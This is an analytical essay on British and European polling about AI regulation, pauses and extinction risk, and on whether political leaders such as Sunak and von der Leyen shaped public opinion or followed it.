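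This list overlaps with the EU's AI Act, which treats the use of AI in recruitment and welfare decisions as high-risk. None of the listed harms has much to do with extinction. DSIT similarly found that large majorities want legislation on bias and transparency as well as safety.

Britons agree less about who should be in charge. In 2022 the most common choice for keeping AI safe was an independent regulator, with 41%. Among people aged 18 to 24, 43% thought the companies that develop AI should be responsible, compared with 17% of those over 55. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies As 89% Support Independent AI Oversight* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute polling found 89% support for an independent regulator. Respondents in 2022 chose who should be responsible, while those in 2025 said whether they supported one particular body, so the two figures don't show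 that support doubled.

The Institute also used that poll to argue that the government's retreat from legislation was out of step with the public, so it had an interest in the result. Some of the poll's questions were hard to disagree with. For example, 91% thought AI systems should treat people fairly, according to the start-up news site TechRound. A more revealing finding is that 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when making the rules. That suspicion may explain much of the demand for an *independent* regulator. Pew's finding that 57% of UK adults trusted their country to regulate AI doesn't contradict this, because Pew didn't ask about the government.

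### Proof of safety, bans and pauses

Support for requiring proof that AI is safe before release was 89% in Global Government Forum's agree/disagree poll and 83% in the campaign group AISCC's, but neither poll covered continental Europe. CDEI's nine-country survey did cover it and found support for safety testing, which is a weaker requirement than proof of safety.

Most British polling on bans comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). YouGov did the interviews, so the samples should be as good as in its other polls, but a sponsor chooses the topics and usually influences the wording. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% of Britons favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", 74% wanted to make the government's AI safety institute a regulator, and 71% supported a licensing regime.

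The 73% can't be read as support for a ban, because someone who would accept *slow* development of superintelligence could also support halting "quick" development. An earlier YouGov poll for the group is clearer. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* reports that 60% thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, while 78% supported a global watchdog and 86% a ban on deepfakes. So even in a campaign group's own polling, many more Britons wanted to ban deepfakes than superintelligence. The 60% is still a majority, but "superintelligent" is an alarming word to people who haven't heard it before, and support might be lower if the question mentioned possible medical benefits.

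In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked people in Britain and on the continent the same question about pausing AI development. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue because of the significant benefits. IRTAFAX reports that 45.1% to 50.8% of respondents in each of the six countries chose the pause, and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue. According to Digi24, the UK had the highest share for a pause and Germany the lowest, with France and Spain in between.

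This question has its own flaw, because the first answer combines two opinions. Someone who thinks AI is nowhere near good enough, but is frightened of it, has no answer that fits both views. Support for a pause might be higher without the remark about quality. In Opinium's poll, whose options didn't include that remark, 55% of UK adults wanted either a pause or a complete stop.

Many respondents had little experience of what they wanted to pause. *Itt a felmérés* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, reports that about a third of them had never used AI software or had used it very rarely. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, takes this as a sign that people fear AI before they have much experience of it. That is a fair warning about the pause question, but it doesn't explain in general why people want regulation. In YouGov's survey, 41% of Spaniards used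 AI at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 33% of Germans, yet support for regulation was 14 points higher in Spain.

The paper also reports that 53% of Britons would accept their country falling behind in the technology race in return for safety. That is 25 points below the share who chose regulation over free development a year earlier. A good part of Britain's support for regulation may therefore depend on what people are asked to give up, since losing to other countries is more painful and less abstract than a slower industry.

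Britain's lead over Germany was also much smaller on a pause than on regulation. Britain was 19 points ahead when YouGov asked about effective regulation, but only 6 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 3, when Public First asked about stopping work on more powerful systems. Some of that difference may be due to the year between the polls, since the incidents and warnings of 2026 could have moved German opinion more than British. The simpler reading is that Britons are unusually keen on regulating AI but much less unusual in wanting to pause it.

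## Did leaders follow the public, or the public leaders?

Britons are unusually keen on regulating AI, but no British government has passed a general law on it, so public opinion and policy can't be very closely linked. The order of events is a better test of who influenced whom.

| Date | Leaders, officials and experts | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | |
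| February 2022 | | 7% of Britons name AI as a likely cause of extinction |
| March 2023 | A British white paper leaves AI to existing regulators; over 1,000 researchers and technologists call for a six-month pause | |
| May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies (24 May); the extinction statement appears and Sunak responds (30 May) | 17% of Britons think first of humanity's survival when AI comes up |
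| 31 May to 1 June 2023 | | 17% of Britons name AI as a likely cause of extinction |
| September 2023 | The President of the European Commission quotes the extinction statement | |
| October 2023 | Sunak quotes it too | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | 18% of Britons think first of humanity's survival |
| March to May 2024 | The European Parliament and EU governments adopt the AI Act | |
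| February 2025 | EU leaders at the Paris summit favour lighter rules | |
| August 2025 | | 9 to 16% name AI as a likely cause of extinction in each of nine countries |
| Autumn 2025 | | Majorities in Britain and seven EU countries prefer regulation |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones some of the AI Act's main duties | |
| September 2026 | The British government still has no bill on the most advanced AI | 55 to 65% in each of six countries see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |

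### What Sunak and von der Leyen said

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed existential threats, according to the government's account, which Panickssery (2023) shared that evening in *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and Sunak reposted it, promising to look at the matter carefully. He had already raised AI with other leaders at that month's G7 summit in Japan, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

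Sunak's policy on regulation didn't change. The day after the statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". When asked in June whether he believed there was an existential risk, Sunak first mentioned jobs and misuse, then said some people would call the risks existential (The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*).

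Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in full before Sunak did so in his speech on AI. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, she introduced it by warning against underestimating "the very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then said her first priority was for AI to develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", and urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible.

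Six weeks later, Sunak (2023) quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, but added that people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He was more hesitant than the other leader to warn of extinction. Both leaders proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change.

They disagreed much more about what to do. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", pointed to £100 million already invested in a taskforce, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Von der Leyen already had a bill before the European Parliament. She had promised it in 2019, and the Commission had proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT came out. British talk of extinction and European talk of rights therefore differed partly because the first accompanied a new summit and the second an older bill.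 *Big bang, low bar* notes that discussion of existential risk had reached both Downing Street and the European Parliament before Bletchley.

British politicians weren't united either. A House of Lords committee said in early 2024 that fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*).

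### Three explanations

There are three main ways to explain how British leaders and the public came to talk about extinction:

1. Public pressure. Voters feared an AI catastrophe and leaders responded. Fear should have been high or rising before leaders took up the subject.
2. Persuasion. Leaders and news coverage made people afraid. Fear should have risen after prominent warnings, and risen most where people heard most of them.
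3. Independence. Leaders and voters reacted separately to other things, such as ChatGPT or their own experience of AI. Changes in what leaders said should have had little connection with changes in opinion.

A mixture is possible. News coverage could have frightened the public, for example, while ministers listened mainly to researchers and company heads.

### Did public fear come first?

The low British figure of February 2022 counts against the view that ministers were responding to public pressure, but doesn't rule it out. Public fear could have grown before the next survey and reached ministers through constituents' letters or private polling.

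YouGov asked its "first thought" question in May 2023, and the extinction statement came out on 30 May, so most or all of the 17% who thought first of humanity's survival probably answered before Sunak commented on the statement. Some public fear therefore came before his comments, but a prime minister following public opinion would more obviously have talked about jobs and everyday life.

Sunak's own statements also suggest that he was responding to experts more than voters. On 30 May he said that people "will be concerned by the reports", predicting how they would react to the news. In October he said that leaders had to take the risks seriously because so many of the biggest developers were warning about them. He also talked about addressing the public's fears, and politicians aren't always reliable about their own motives. But he told people not to lose sleep over extinction, which would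 be a strange response to a public that was demanding action on it.

General unease fits this explanation better, because Ipsos found in 2023 that Britons were already more nervous about AI than people in the continental countries it surveyed. That could have made AI safety look like a popular cause. But general unease doesn't explain why the government focused on extinction rather than another worry people might have had about AI.

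### Did leaders or the news make people afraid?

The timing of the rise to 17% in YouGov's survey initially makes persuasion look more plausible, but the survey can't separate the effects of the statement and Sunak's response, which came out on the same day. It also can't separate them from the effects of earlier events that spring, such as the call for a pause in March or the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak more freely.

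The following six months are a better test of leaders' influence because they included both speeches and the summit. Over that period, the share of Britons who thought first of humanity's survival barely changed. If YouGov interviewed about 2,000 people for each poll, it could have missed a rise of around 2 points, but not a large one.

Low trust may be part of the reason. In the week of the summit, YouGov found that only 14% of Britons were confident that current and future UK governments could regulate AI effectively. Confidence was low even among voters for the prime minister's own party, at 17% of Conservative voters compared with 13% of Labour voters. Only 18% of Britons expected technology companies to develop AI responsibly. These figures don't suggest that leaders had much power to change minds, although people can believe a warning from someone they don't trust to fix the problem.

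The idea that leaders persuaded the public fits later events even less well. British worry about AI rose sharply between August 2024 and June 2026, according to the ONS, while European leaders were putting more emphasis on investment and less on danger.

### How much did the newspapers say?

News coverage is more likely than leaders' speeches to have shaped public opinion. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) analyses 1,682 headlines about AI from June 2022 to May 2023 in two newspapers each from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The number rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 1,409 in the six months after. The Guardian and The New York Times published the most, followed by the two Spanish papers and then the two German ones. The French papers were in the bottom half.

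A Briton may therefore have seen more headlines about AI than a French person that winter. But two papers are a small sample of a national press, and the Guardian has many readers outside Britain. The researchers combined features such as human-like verbs, clickbait and mentions of an AI uprising into an index of "AI anxiety", which doesn't measure how often papers wrote about extinction. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 61% in the regional papers and fell by 7% in the national ones.

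In September 2026, France and Britain were almost level on the risk that AI would destroy humanity. If the number of headlines determined how afraid people were, France should have been much less fearful than Britain. But September 2026 was more than three years after the headlines, and French coverage may have caught up by then.

A University of Nottingham blog post reports that a search of the British press on 8 June 2023 found over 2,000 articles on existential risk. The post doesn't give a comparable figure for the continental press.

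Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closer to a comparison. They collected news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an OpenAI language model to summarise and classify the AI harms each article mentioned. Among European articles that mentioned any harm, 9.0% covered existential risks, compared with 7.2% worldwide. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 34.3% of those European articles.

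"European" is misleading here because the researchers collected only articles in English. Of the 7,081 European articles they began with, 4,846 came from British outlets, 1,320 from Irish, 253 from German and 217 from French. The results are mostly about the British and Irish press, and they suggest that even there, rights received nearly four times as much attention as extinction.

The 9.0% may also be too high. In a test against human annotators, the model found 95% of the existential risks they had marked, but a quarter of the items it labelled existential were ones they had not. Correcting for both errors would lower the figure to about 7%. The instructions printed in the appendix define existential threats as unequal access to AI. This looks like a copying mistake, though judging by the test results, it seems to have had little effect on the labelling.

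The same three researchers' other study from that year, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covers Britain and five other countries, none in continental Europe. Among British articles that mentioned harms, 38% covered malicious use of AI and 37% social, economic or environmental damage. Their review of earlier research mentions separate studies of British, German and Dutch coverage, and comparisons of Britain with the United States, but no study that compares how much British and continental newspapers wrote about extinction.

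### What experiments show about warnings

Experiments can show whether warnings change opinions, because the researchers decide who sees them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited through Prolific. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

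The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

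If one person in four moved up one step, the average would rise by a quarter of a point. For a change of that size to explain YouGov's 10-percentage-point rise between 2022 and 2023, two in five of those people would have to have been on the verge of adding AI to their list. That share seems high for five headlines, but the public saw headlines like these for months.

Both results come from Americans. The British participants were only in the second experiment, which asked about likelihood and impact instead of capability, and Hoes and Gilardi do not report British results separately in their article. They also found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction made people worry less about immediate harms.

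In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more exposure. They questioned 97 Americans before and after giving them excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. The readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. The results were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions on AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, and 37 times more probable for opinions on safety testing. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure how strong the evidence is, not how far opinions moved.

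The articles clearly made AI look worse to readers, but the results were inconclusive on whether they made readers think humans would lose control of it. That was the closest question to belief in catastrophe that Hou and colleagues asked. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations, some of which described AI in human terms, and describing it that way had little or no effect on their views.

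*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the largest shift, but its sample is the least typical. It covers 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

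People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical of the public, but the difference between newcomers and experts could help explain the British figures. In the spring of 2023 the idea was new to most people, so warnings could have changed many minds. By the autumn most people open to it had probably heard it, and they learned little new from speeches by Sunak and von der Leyen.

All three studies measured opinions soon after people had read or heard the warnings, so they don't show how long the effects last.

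Research suggests that people don't simply follow politicians on AI regulation either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of how survey answers depend on one another, and found that people's views on whether existing EU regulation was appropriate were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements for AI. Among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, however, views on regulation were more closely tied to politics. These are correlations, so they can't rule out that politicians influenced both answers.

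### Did leaders and the public move separately?

The timing best fits the view that public opinion moved independently of leaders. British opinion hardly changed during the months when leaders talked most about extinction, and worry rose when they talked about it less. Ipsos also recorded a rise in nervousness across countries after ChatGPT's release, which suggests a common cause regardless of what each country's leaders were saying.

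But the evidence would fit the view that leaders and the public acted independently more easily than the other two explanations, because that view predicts no pattern, and a few surveys separated by long gaps could easily miss one. Most likely, the same researchers and company heads influenced British ministers directly and the public through news coverage of their warnings.

### Majorities for regulation, leaders for less of it

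Leaders' position on regulation is the clearest evidence that they weren't following the public. At the Paris summit of February 2025, EU and national leaders took a position that YouGov sums up as "regulation out, investment in". French president Emmanuel Macron said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". Seven months later, majorities in all seven EU countries that YouGov surveyed, including France, put effective regulation ahead of faster development.

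Leaders argued that Europe was falling behind, and many voters seem to have agreed at least in part, though they still preferred regulation. Only 5 to 13% in each country thought European technology firms were better than American or Chinese ones, and in most of the countries people thought European firms were worse than Chinese ones.

The EU has since loosened its law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover areas such as the use of AI in recruitment, which Europeans had told Eurobarometer they disliked. But the Omnibus also tightened some rules by banning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

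Britain has a larger majority in favour of regulating AI, but its AI law is less extensive. Sunak asked in 2023 how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Governments of both main parties have therefore largely failed to pass the regulation that most of the public wants.

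The disagreement differs slightly between the EU and Britain, because EU leaders relaxed a law that still exists, whereas Britain has no such law. YouGov's question mentioned neither the EU's delay nor a British bill, so it doesn't show that voters opposed their leaders' particular decisions.

### Does it matter if few people vote on it?

One reply is that leaders can choose their own approach to AI because most voters care more about other issues, such as the cost of living, and a politician loses little by ignoring their views on AI. Von der Leyen claimed otherwise in her 2023 speech, when she listed AI alongside war, climate change, housing and jobs as something young people would think about in the polling booth. Most of the evidence is against her, including the 2026 American poll in which few voters counted AI among their most important issues.

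The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily relate extinction to their own lives, and that nearer harms such as job losses worry them more. The paper was written to advise on campaigning, but its argument agrees with what Britons say comes to mind first.

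Low salience explains how leaders in both places could favour lighter rules than their voters did. It would also explain how Sunak could put extinction at the centre of a summit when most people were thinking about jobs, but not why he wanted to. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that company heads saw the power of the extinction story and pushed it, and that politicians probably found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. It notes that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules moments after quoting the statement, and accuses her of later pushing to weaken the AI Act.

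Sunak's meeting with three company heads six days before the statement fits that argument. But academics with no AI company to promote also signed the statement, and a prime minister who found their reasoning convincing would have acted much the same way.
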